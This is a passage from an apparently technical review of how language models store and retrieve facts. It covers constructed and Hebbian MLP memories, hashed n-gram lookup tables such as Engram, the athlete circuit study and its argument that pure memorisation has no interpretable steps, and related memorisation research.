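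The decoder can be random too. A random projection roughly preserves dot products, so the correct value still scores highest if the code is long enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, although tightly clustered value vectors need longer codes. In the finished network, $G$ and $D$ are random and $E$ contains only ones and zeros, so all the associations between keys and values are in $A$.

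The random gates do a job similar to hashing, since they contain no facts and make keys separable that a linear layer would confuse. But the facts are in the second reading of the same neurons, not in a later layer. The expanded keys also don't have to look unrelated to each other, because the exact equations have a solution as long as no key is a linear combination of the others. The general guarantee covers keys in general position, which summed names are not if the list contains all four combinations of two first names and two surnames. The two-hot version shows that a gated layer can handle that case as well.

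### An MLP as a sum of stored pairs

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, replace the equations with a sum. Their name for the network comes from Hebb's rule in neuroscience, under which connections grow stronger between cells that are active together. $A$ and $G$ are both random, and each neuron multiplies its two readings without any further non-linear function:

$$\phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}.$$

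Here $v_i$ is the value that belongs to key $k_i$. To store a fact, one expands the key into $\phi(k_i)$, multiplies it by the value and adds the product to $B$. For a new input $z$, the output is the sum of all stored values, each weighted by $\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(z)$. With enough neurons, this weight is close to $(k_i \cdot z)^2$, up to a constant factor, so the values whose keys are most similar to the input count most.

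Suppose the memory stores only two facts, that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball. Let each name be the sum of two perpendicular token vectors of length 1. The table shows how strongly each name retrieves "basketball" from the memory without and with the expansion.

| Input | Without expansion | With quadratic expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
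| Michael Duncan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The linear memory can't distinguish the four names. Squaring the similarity gives one complete match a higher score than two half matches, so a threshold of 3 separates the real players from the recombined names.

The same mechanism makes errors when many stored keys resemble the input. Garcia and colleagues measure this with the margin, the correct value's score minus the score of a competitor $v_j$. With $K(k,z) = \phi(k)\cdot\phi(z)$, it is

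$$\underbrace{(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i\; K(k_i,k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t\; K(k_t,k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}.$$

The signal comes from the stored fact that matches the input, and the cross-talk comes from all the others. If keys and values are spread evenly in all directions, the cross-talk for $F$ facts and $m$ neurons is at most proportional to $\sqrt{F\log F/(md)}$. Names are not spread evenly. If the memory also stores 20 baseball players called Michael, each adds 1 to baseball when the input is Michael Jordan, for a total of 20, while his own entry adds only 4 to basketball. A version by Garcia and colleagues reduces this kind of cross-talk by rescaling the expanded keys so that directions common to many of them count for less.

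The expansion differs from a hash because it preserves some similarity. Two names whose vectors have a cosine of 0.5 have a cosine of about 0.25 after the expansion, whereas ideal hash codes would have a cosine near 0. The difference is greater for similar inputs. Those with a cosine of 0.95 keep a cosine of about 0.90, but an ideal hash gives them unrelated codes. If a second layer expanded only the first layer's output, the cosines would become 0.06 and 0.81. A few layers of this kind could separate different names and still give similar outputs for slightly disturbed copies of the same name.

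An MLP inside a transformer never receives a perfectly clean key, so it needs to tolerate small disturbances. Garcia and colleagues tested a one-layer transformer on strings of random tokens that contain one key, and the model must output that key's value at the end. They trained an attention block, froze it and inserted trained MLPs of different widths. The MLPs stored every fact as soon as all the margins were positive, but the transformer became accurate only when the smallest margin was well above zero.

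Dugan and colleagues found a related tradeoff between the number of facts an MLP can store and how well a transformer can use the MLP. The MLP's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it magnifies a small change in its input, predicted its usability. A strict hash is an extreme case because any change in the input produces a new code. If an early layer hashed the residual stream at "Jordan" this strictly, a slight influence from an earlier word could change the code and make the lookup fail. Training may therefore favor layers that scramble names only partly, which would fit the incomplete break in linear structure in Pythia.

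### What constructed MLPs can show

When the vectors are well spread, the number of parameters both constructions need to store $F$ facts grows roughly in proportion to $F \log F$, as it does in trained models. But MLPs trained by gradient descent on the same facts need roughly 20 times fewer parameters than Dugan and colleagues' calculated version and 6 to 10 times fewer than Garcia and colleagues' best one.

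A matching growth rate is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because one of the two constructions reaches it by solving equations and the other by adding up products. Both constructions also receive ready-made keys. In the transformer tests, the key is a single token, so the model doesn't have to find where a name begins or join its parts. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis covers constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers and does not yet extend to pretrained language models.

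They also prove that every MLP is a Hebbian memory in the rescaled sense, which seems to be a claim about trained models. Take any inputs $x_i$ and record the MLP's outputs $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, where $\phi$ now stands for the neurons' activations in any MLP. Let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$ over the $F$ inputs. If $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse, then for every $z$

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\,\hat\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = \mathrm{MLP}(z).$$

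The left side is a memory that stores the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The identity holds for any weights and any sufficiently varied inputs, including random noise. It is useful for analysing MLPs, but it is not evidence that training stored particular names in them, because the same MLP can equally be written as a memory of random noise.

Editing experiments show that lookup and delivery can be cleanly separated in such a network. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer containing a frozen fact-storing MLP on made-up text about books and their authors. They then replaced the MLP with one with 10 per cent of the facts changed. The swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines changed facts, unchanged facts and paraphrased questions, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that edit existing weights. The model's perplexity on the remaining text, which measures how badly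 it predicts that text, rose by only 2 per cent. The facts were separable because the training set-up kept them in one frozen component, a constraint that pretrained models don't have.

### A table addressed by the last few tokens

In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek published Engram, a component that adds a real hash table to a language model. It hashes token ids, which are exact, so it avoids the problem of noisy keys. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary transformers spend several layers rebuilding information that a table could supply at once. They reproduce an example from a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had a model describe the residual stream at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described a country in the United Kingdom after the first two layers, a royal title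 after layer 4, and Diana only after layer 6.

When Engram reaches "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", it first replaces each token with a canonical id. Capitalised and lower-case forms of a word share one id, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. Engram then takes the last two ids, here "michael" and "jordan", and separately the last three, which include the word before the name. Eight hash functions turn each sequence into eight row numbers, and each row number selects a learned vector from its own table. The 16 vectors are joined end to end into a memory vector $e$. Training adjusts the vectors in the tables but not the hash functions, which are fixed arithmetic on the ids.

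The network needs several hashes because different sequences inevitably share rows. About 98,000 canonical ids make nearly 10 billion ordered pairs. If a table had a million rows, each row would serve about 10,000 possible pairs, though most of these never occur in text. Two pairs that share a row in one table will almost never share rows in all eight, so the eight rows together still identify the pair.

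Next, a gate controls how much of the memory vector enters the residual stream. Let $h$ be the stream at "Jordan", $W_K$ and $W_V$ two learned matrices, and norm a rescaling to a standard length. The gate and the output are

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is very sensitive. In 2,560 dimensions, leaving out learned scaling factors, a cosine of 0.05 between the two vectors gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. A short convolution also mixes in gated vectors from a few earlier positions. Cheng and colleagues' model has four parallel copies of the residual stream, each with its own gate.

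Engram is close to the strong form of the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, because its hash ignores a name's meaning and its table stores what the model learns about the name. Like the hypothesised lookup layers, it doesn't separately check that an entry belongs to the name. Its gates partly make up for this by suppressing vectors that don't fit the context. But each gate only scales a vector, so it can't distinguish between two people with the same name.

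The fixed hash also combines a set number of tokens, regardless of where a name begins. "Michael Jordan" always selects the same rows from the pair tables, but the one-token name "Paris" selects different rows after "in" and after "visit". A misspelled name selects unrelated rows. "Diana, Princess of Wales" is too long for a three-token key, so the lookup at "Wales" can at most retrieve an entry for the title, and other layers still have to add the information from "Diana".

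### What the table changed

Cheng and colleagues trained their models on the same 262 billion tokens. The baseline is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs and activates only a few of them for each token. For Engram-27B, they reduced the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this saved for hash tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Engram-40B also has 55 selectable experts, but its tables have 18.5 billion parameters. All three models use 3.8 billion parameters per token.

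| | Baseline | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| PopQA (entities, many obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At equal size, the tables raised the score on BBH by 5 points but on PopQA by only 0.2, although a table of names should help most on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues explain that with the tables, the early layers no longer have to rebuild fixed phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

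To see what the tables contribute, Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables' output in a trained model. The model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its score on factual benchmarks and 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. As they acknowledge, this test exaggerates how much the rest of the network lacks, because the network was never trained to work without the tables. The baseline, which has no table, does almost as well as Engram-27B on the factual questions, so its expert MLPs must hold many of the facts that Engram-27B keeps in its tables. The comparison doesn't show which of the baseline's layers hold them.

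Cheng and colleagues varied the table's position in a smaller, 12-layer model. With all 1.6 billion table parameters in one place, layer 2 worked best, lowering the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. The benefit was smaller at layer 1 and at deeper layers. They suggest that the gate needs one round of attention to take account of the context, while a table placed later comes after the early layers have already done the work it could have saved. In a version with tables at layers 2 and 6, removing the context-dependent gate, the canonical ids or the separate gates for the four streams hurt performance most.

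The best evidence that the tables replace work done by ordinary layers comes from named entities. Cheng and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and compared Engram-27B with the baseline using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. Layer 5 of Engram-27B was most like layer 12 or so of the baseline, a figure that comes from a weighted average over the five most similar layers. The table probably supplies something that the baseline develops later. But most models finish joining tokens well before layer 12, so the match may reflect more than the joining of names.

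### Which names open the gate

Cheng and colleagues show gates opening at the ends of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "Princess of Wales", and at the ends of ordinary phrases such as "By the way". Engram-27B has eight gates per token, and the examples come from the gates that track such patterns best, so we can't judge from them how typical this behaviour is.

DeepSeek later included Engram tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by a separate team, reports that this version hashes sequences of two, three and four tokens, again with eight hashes each, and has tables at layers 2 and 15. The tables make up 40 per cent of the model's file size. Replacing their contents with zeros lowered the model's PopQA accuracy by 36.8 points, from about 52 per cent to about 16. The answers remained well formed but contained the wrong facts.

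In this model the gates tend to be larger for rare sequences. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", about a little-known novel, the gate was 0.035 at the word "The", whose pair rows came up about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens. At the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", whose rows came up at most 15 times, the gate was between 0.20 and 0.26. Over 4,000 PopQA questions, the rank correlation between the gate and how often a pair row occurs was −0.40 at layer 2.

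Chen and colleagues also compressed the tables to about one bit per stored number. Performance fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of entities and by 1.5 points on the most popular. They conclude that much of what the tables contribute is knowledge of rare entities that the rest of the network doesn't recover by itself. The other layers seem to need less help with frequent names.

Gate size depends on context as well as rarity. The pair "a good" selects the same rows wherever it appears, but the combined squared gates at layer 15 were 57 times larger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". A large gate means that the retrieved vector passes through, but it doesn't show that the vector contains facts about a name.

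### Tables at other depths and with learned keys

Alibaba has also adopted the idea in its Qwen models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in n-gram tables. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports experiments on where to put the tables and how large to make them, and the results fit Cheng and colleagues' explanation less well.

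In the placement test, the Qwen Team added tables of a fixed size to one model at different depths. Without a table, the model's loss was 1.585 and its average score on nine benchmarks was 45.4.

| Layer with the table | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| 4 | 1.544 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

A table at layer 25 lowered the loss as much as a table at layer 2, even though the first 24 layers can't use what it retrieves. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more stored associations, whatever the depth at which they enter. The Qwen Team chose layer 2 because the system can then fetch the vectors from slower memory while the first layer runs.

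A second experiment kept the model's total size fixed and made room for the tables by removing experts, as Cheng and colleagues had done. Moving a quarter of the parameters into tables lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197 but didn't clearly improve benchmark scores. When the team added tables without removing anything, the loss kept falling as the tables grew, but most benchmark scores rose and then levelled off. Canonical ids gave no consistent gain, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found them important. The two teams used different architectures and training data, so it is hard to say which result would generalise.

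Neither design can recognise that two differently spelled sequences mean the same thing, apart from variants such as capital letters. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation by computing the address from the residual stream instead of the token ids. At each position, a learned matrix produces a list of numbers, and each number becomes 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. Each group of four bits forms a symbol with 16 possible values and has its own table. The group's symbols at the last two or three positions give the row number directly, so there are 256 rows per group for pairs and 4,096 for triples. The groups can identify a name together but not individually.

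Similar inputs tend to get the same addresses under this scheme, which makes it closer to what an MLP could compute. If the matrix were random, two residual-stream vectors with a cosine of 0.9 would agree on about 54 per cent of their four-bit symbols, and vectors with a cosine of 0.5 on about 20 per cent. A learned matrix could give spelling variants of a name the same addresses and still separate different people. Zheng and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 35 billion tokens and report that the scheme's average score on five benchmarks was 1.4 points higher than that of a mixture of experts of similar size, and 0.6 points higher than that of the same model with Engram tables. These differences are small, and the significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

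### Whether early layers do the table's job

The gains alone don't support Cheng and colleagues' inference that ordinary early layers simulate a lookup, because extra storage could help a model whether its early layers already retrieve facts about names, do so badly, or don't do so at all. The large effect on rare entities in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggests that the table partly supplies what other layers lack. The Qwen placement results suggest this too, because a late table helps without reducing what the early layers must compute.

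The results at equal size are better evidence that a table can replace part of a network. In Engram-27B, the tables stored many facts that the baseline stored in its experts, and the representations of names matched those from deeper layers of the baseline. Running the athlete experiments on such a pair of models would show whether the table had also replaced the lookup in the early MLPs. If it had, a linear probe should predict an athlete's sport almost as accurately right after the table at layer 2 as after layer 6, and ablating the MLPs in between should hardly reduce recall. In the baseline, the probe's accuracy should rise gradually over the same layers, as it does in Pythia. If accuracy rose gradually in both models, the table would be adding to the early layers' work rather than replacing it.

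Even if a lookup table could replace a model's early layers, this would show only that the layers do the same job as the table, not that they do it by hashing. Engram hashes exact token ids, Lngram learns addresses that can keep similar inputs together, and the Hebbian MLP weights its stored values by squared similarity. All three can map a key to an associated vector, so an ordinary early layer that a table could replace might work like any of them.

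## The argument that pure memorisation has no interpretable steps

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent six or seven person-months on the athlete project without finding out how MLPs 2 to 6 turn a name into a sport. In the fourth post of the series, they argue that this may have been impossible, because a network that only memorises unrelated facts may have no intermediate steps to interpret. The argument would apply equally to a hash, a Hebbian memory or any other lookup mechanism.

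### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

The team defines pure memorisation as a task in which the training examples don't help with new examples, beyond showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help predict Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, the training examples reveal rules that also apply to new ones.

The post illustrates the difference with two sets of red and blue points. In one set the colours are random, so a network has to memorise every point. In the other, the points form a checkerboard of nine clusters, and a network only has to work out which cluster a point belongs to. A macrofeature is a general property shared by many examples, such as "in cluster 4". A microfeature applies to only one example or a few closely related ones. In the athlete task, "the name is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature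 and "the first name is George" is a macrofeature, though it hardly helps to predict a sport. "Plays basketball" is also a macrofeature, but the network has it only after finding the answer, so the team counts only features that are available at the point of lookup.

From these definitions the argument runs as follows.

1. In a pure memorisation task, no available macrofeature helps to predict the answer. If one did, the network could use it to make better guesses about new examples.
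2. Each intermediate state must therefore represent either a macrofeature that is irrelevant to the answer or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures.
3. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple operations on intermediate states that have a recognisable meaning.
4. A network that only memorises therefore has no circuit explanation, except the complete list of inputs and outputs.

That list is the lookup table. The team doesn't find this surprising, since a table has no internal structure and a network that computes the same function need not have any either. The team presents the argument as a summary of its intuitions, not a rigorous proof.

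### Every neuron as a table

One exact interpretation of a neuron is always available. Over a finite set of names $S$, a neuron's activation $h$ is

$$h(x) = \sum_{n \in S} h(n)\,[x = n],$$

where $[x = n]$ is 1 if the input is the name $n$ and 0 otherwise. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, it represents 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge", and so on through the list. Adding neurons together adds their tables, so a layer or a whole network has the same form. Training finds weights for which the summed tables give the right answer for every name.

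This interpretation is much longer than what it explains. For the 10,000 combinations of first name and surname in the non-linear excess experiment, the tables of all 50,000 neurons would have 500 million entries, while the five layers have only about 260 million weights. The final table has only 1,500 entries, one of three sports for each athlete.

A neuron in a network that generalises has such a table too. In an image classifier, one could list a neuron's activation on every image, but a shorter description may fit the list, such as "high when there is a vertical edge on the left". The team claims that the neurons in a network doing pure memorisation have no shorter description.

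### How random facts about people are

Few real facts fit the definition of pure memorisation exactly. The team calls the intermediate cases memorisation with rules of thumb. In English plurals, for example, adding "s" usually works, but a learner has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Athletes' sports are also an intermediate case. The probe on the summed tokens showed that the separate name tokens give some hints about the sport, but the circuit is far more accurate than those hints allow. The team would expect to find macrofeatures that produce the hints, while the remaining accuracy would still need a lookup.

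Facts can also help to predict each other even if a name predicts none of them. The post's example is a set of points whose colours and shapes are both unpredictable, but nearly all the blue points are circles. An athlete's team and sport are more strongly connected, because the team determines the sport. The three American major leagues have 92 teams. If all were equally common, storing a player's team would take about 6.5 bits, and storing the sport separately would take another 1.6. A model could save those 1.6 bits, about a fifth of the total, by finding the team first and deriving the sport from it. "Plays for the Chicago Bulls" would then be a meaningful intermediate state.

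A reader of the series suggested that models may memorise facts through much less obvious connections. People often remember an arbitrary fact by linking it to something they already know, and a network might likewise amplify coincidences between facts because that takes fewer training examples. Researchers could in principle find these links, though each would be specific to one fact. The evidence from Pythia doesn't support this idea. If its early MLPs derived many facts about Michael Jordan from each other, the same neurons should have mattered for several of them, but the team found almost no correlation in which neurons mattered across facts.

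Some memorised content has no regularities for a model to exploit. In a reply to Nanda and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gives the example of canary strings, unique codes that people put in test data so that developers can filter it out of training sets. Language models can often reproduce some of these strings. The argument is strongest for them, since knowing one string doesn't help predict another.

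A network can also memorise individual examples while it learns general rules. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image classifier trained only on correct labels. A single extra layer was then trained to predict random labels, assigned to the same training images, from the classifier's activations. It predicted the labels of a substantial share of the images from the activations of later layers, but almost none from those of the first layer. It also failed when the classifier still had its initial random weights, so training must have made the images easier to tell apart. The activations of a network that generalises can therefore contain microfeatures alongside macrofeatures, and a language model trained on both grammar and biographies probably has a similar mixture.

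### Whether the intermediate states must be arbitrary

A macrofeature can affect the answer even if it doesn't help to predict it on its own, so the second step of the argument is invalid. In the worked example of hashing with four names, neither the first name nor the surname alone gives any clue to who plays basketball, but the readout needs both.

This gives a researcher a starting point, because one can interpret the inputs and say what kind of operation joins them, but it doesn't help much in interpreting the weights. In a network that stores facts about thousands of people, how strongly a neuron responds to "Michael" would depend on all the Michaels it helps to classify, and might not follow any simple rule.

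The definitions also depend on what counts as an example. In the sport task, "is Michael Jordan" is true of one example. In a language model's training data, Jordan appears in many documents, with different questions, nicknames and languages. Suppose each person's name has 5 forms and the model stores 20 facts about each person. A table from name form and question to answer needs 100 entries per person. If the model first maps the name to an identity and then maps the identity to facts, it needs only 5 + 20 = 25. It can also generalise, because a fact learned from text that uses one form of the name becomes available for the other four. By the post's own standard, the identity is then a useful macrofeature. Chan also classes a feature for Michael Jordan as a macrofeature. Qwen2.5-7B has entity cells that respond to several spellings of a name, which suggests that at least one model has such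 a step.

Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. They think it fairly likely that Pythia has an intermediate feature for each person, though they expect few meaningful features for groups of people. However, they argue that finding such features wouldn't explain how the MLPs' weights compute them. The identity splits the lookup table in two, one from "Michael" plus "Jordan" to a particular man and one from that man to basketball, but both mappings are still arbitrary.

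### Understanding a method without meaningful states

The claim that only the table remains also depends on the idea that an explanation must give every state a meaning. A programmer can explain a computer's hash table completely, even though the codes in it mean nothing. The neurons in the memory that Garcia and colleagues constructed have no meaning either, but the memory weights stored values by a clear rule. From that rule, but not from the list of inputs and outputs, one can predict which names the memory will confuse and how many more neurons it needs as the number of facts grows.

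The best explanation of a memorising network could therefore be a short description of its method together with the facts it stores. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* calls this kind of method "feature recall" and contrasts it with combining simple features into complex ones. One can read any linear map as retrieving stored vectors, each scaled by an input activation. This idea makes a lookup easier to describe, but it doesn't help us work out which facts a given weight helps to store when thousands of facts overlap.

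The team allows that there may be an explanation of how a lookup is organised. Its objection is that it knew no efficient way to search the many variants of each hypothesis it had ruled out. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it does not show that there is nothing to find.

### Too few athletes, and a toy model

The athlete experiments were also limited by a small dataset, a problem unrelated to memorisation. The athletes' sports contain about 2,400 bits, or one bit for every 21 neurons in the five layers, and Nanda and colleagues describe the problem as "fairly under-determined". They expect Pythia 2.8B to store more than 50,000 facts in total, so the dataset leaves out most of what shaped these neurons in training. A neuron that responds to French towns, for example, might look like an arbitrary mixture on a list of American athletes.

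Some patterns are real despite the shortage of data. If all 50,000 neurons were unrelated to sport, the best of them would by chance separate about 500 baseball players from the other 1,000 athletes with a ROC AUC of about 57 per cent. The baseball neuron in layer 5 reaches 89 per cent, so its connection with baseball is real. By the post's definitions, this doesn't count against the argument, because the neuron represents the answer rather than an intermediate step.

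To avoid the shortage of data, the team trained small networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. The team knew all the data for this task and could generate as much as it wanted. It reports that these networks were no easier to interpret, and that it found neither sparse structure nor meaningful intermediate states.

The experiments are unpublished. Chan noticed that the fourth post, which supposedly described them, contained no trained models. He later added that, according to a private message from the team, it had run several toy experiments but left them out because the results were "uniformly negative". These results suggest that more data alone would not have solved the problem in Pythia, but it is hard to conclude more from them because the team hasn't said how large the networks were, which methods it tried or what it would have counted as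 success.

### Networks trained on random facts

Later studies have reported such experiments, and one found a step that is easy to interpret. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on made-up facts about 4,096 subjects. The facts covered up to 16 relations, analogous to "birthplace" in real data. Each relation paired subjects with attributes at random, so within a relation, the facts about some subjects did not help predict the facts about others.

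After training, each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes. For each relation, a linear map fitted on some subjects read the correct attribute almost perfectly from the embeddings of the others. When the researchers changed the part of a subject's embedding that encoded one attribute, the model's answer for that relation changed and its other answers stayed mostly the same. They then froze the MLP, drew new random facts and calculated embeddings that encoded them. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions correctly. It had learned to select the attribute for the queried relation, and the facts themselves were in the embeddings.

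When the network had too few embedding dimensions, 78 to 84 per cent of its wrong answers were other attributes of the same subject, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. A network trained on arbitrary facts can therefore contain a meaningful operation and make explainable mistakes.

However, the operation comes after the lookup. Each subject was a single token, so the network could store its attributes in a row of the embedding table, whereas Pythia's early MLPs have to compute such a vector for "Michael Jordan". Ravfogel and colleagues also ran a control closer to Pythia's situation, in which they fixed the embeddings at random values so that the network had to store the facts in its other weights. It still memorised them all, but for 16 relations it needed 512 dimensions instead of 128. Linear maps could not recover attributes from the embeddings and recovered them only moderately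 well from later activations. At similar accuracy, the proportion of errors that were another attribute of the same subject fell from 84 to 39 per cent. These results weaken the team's argument as it applies to how a model delivers facts, but much less as it applies to how MLPs look them up.

Ravfogel and colleagues also probed five pretrained language models at the last token of real names. Attributes became easier to read through the middle layers, as in Pythia. They note that this evidence is only correlational, whereas in the small network they intervened on the vectors.

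How much structure a network develops may depend on how the facts it learns are connected. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts storing facts as separate key–value pairs with storing them so that the arrangement of the embeddings reflects how entities are related. It finds that the key–value account is sufficient for disjoint facts and seems inadequate only when facts depend on each other. But it also finds that a meaningful arrangement can arise when a model trains on isolated facts, which it cannot fully explain.

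Evidence from image classification seems to support the team. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same photographs with the same random labels, each from a different random starting point. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident during training but also disagreed more with each other, while networks trained on true labels disagreed little. The networks trained on random labels therefore had no common solution for a researcher to discover, at least in how they handled unfamiliar inputs.

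The experiment shows that the networks compute different functions, but they could still share a method. If 20 networks all used hash and lookup with different random codes, they would also give the same answers for stored items and unrelated answers for new ones.

Attri and Guth also tested whether a network memorises each image independently. If it did, the number of times it had to see an image shouldn't depend on how many others were in the set. In fact larger sets needed fewer presentations per image. With the batch size and learning rate fixed, the number needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy on $n$ images followed

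$$t(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

For random labels, $a$ was 34.7 and $b$ about 75,000, which gives about 59 presentations for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Attri and Guth conclude that the network doesn't learn arbitrary associations independently of each other, and they leave the cause open.

The formula allows a simpler explanation. Multiplying it by $n$ gives a total of $an + b$ presentations, where $a$ is the number needed per image and $b$ is a fixed number needed to start up. The value of $b$ was almost the same for true labels, random labels and images made of random pixels, so it may reflect a general early phase of training. After that phase, each additional image adds $a$ presentations, as one would expect if the network stored each image independently.

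### Weak classifiers and training data

If the neurons have no individual meaning, the lookup might still have a statistical description. The team mainly suggests bagging, which sums many weak classifiers. On a question with two possible answers, 2,500 classifiers with unrelated errors, each right 51 per cent of the time, would be right about 84 per cent of the time by majority vote, and 10,000 would reach about 98 per cent. Bagging would also give a testable prediction of how quickly accuracy falls as random neurons are removed. The team doubts how useful this description would be, since it would explain why the answer is reliable but would not let anyone read the model's knowledge from its weights.

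Another option is to ask why the model gives an answer instead of how it computes it, and to look for the cause in the training data. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For a query $q$ and a training example $m$, the estimated fall in the loss on the query is proportional to

$$\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(m),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and $H$ a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. For a toy network trained on a list of facts this would be uninformative, since everyone knows which example taught which fact. For a language model it could help to separate memory from rules of thumb. If the most influential documents for "basketball" are about Michael Jordan, the model has probably memorised the fact. If they are about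 other athletes with similar names, it is probably guessing.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach to text that models reproduce word for word. It divides the change in a model's loss during training among the training steps, the parameters and the data. It then characterises memorisation by how large the updates are, how sensitive the prediction is to them, and how well the two align. Features based on this decomposition are better than the loss alone at predicting which sequences a model will memorise, especially in larger models and early in training. They don't show how the model stores a sequence it has learned.

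The distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures may be measurable in the weights. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how the average loss over a dataset changes when the weights shift slightly in a given direction. The average hardly changes along a direction that stores one memorised item, because very few examples depend on it, but changes much more along a direction that supports a general ability, which affects many examples. Goodfire uses this difference to suppress memorised content. The measure can't separate a memorised fact from a rule that the model rarely uses, because both affect few examples.

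### What the researchers concluded

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box that produces multi-token embeddings, much as researchers already treat the table of single-token embeddings. They expect most of the computation that matters for understanding a model's behaviour to happen in later layers, which use these vectors. They still count the failure as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole model, and they are unsure whether anyone should keep working on the lookup itself.

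Chan agrees that memorisation is a large part of the reason to be pessimistic about that ambition. He identifies the worst case with hash and lookup, where there would be no non-trivial features to recover. He hopes that no important reasoning depends heavily on uninterpretable memorisation. Researchers could then recognise the circuits that use facts without knowing how the model retrieves them. If he continued, he would study more toy models of memorisation.

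Some work on verbatim text fits this hope. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the components that matter at the point where a model's output either follows a memorised passage or departs from it. The circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, but those that only continue it can't start one. Mechanisms that prevent recitation transferred well between kinds of text, while those that trigger it depended more on context. The study identifies which components control retrieval but doesn't explain how their weights encode the passage.

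About a year after the series appeared, Nanda reviewed it for the LessWrong forum. He still thought the project had been a good idea to try, but he considered the results fairly negative and the problem "cursed". He had since moved towards other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider network in which few units are active at once. He ranked the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased, and he thought its probing techniques were widely useful. He thought the project had taken much longer than it should have, and he had seen only a few scattered attempts to build on it.

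## What feature methods recover from factual recall

Transcoders, which Nanda turned to after the athlete project, are among the methods that split a model's activations or weights into parts small enough to label. Researchers can apply these methods to factual recall with two goals. The first is to describe what the early layers produce, for example that the residual stream at "Jordan" contains a "plays basketball" direction after layer 6. The second is to explain how the weights of the early MLPs compute this direction from "Michael" and "Jordan". Google DeepMind similarly distinguishes work on representations from work on circuits, and notes that understanding a circuit usually requires a decent understanding of the representations. The athlete project mostly achieved only the first goal.

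### Sparse autoencoders describe the output

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in a model's activations without anyone choosing them in advance. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, and researchers train it to reproduce its own input. For a residual-stream vector $x$ it computes

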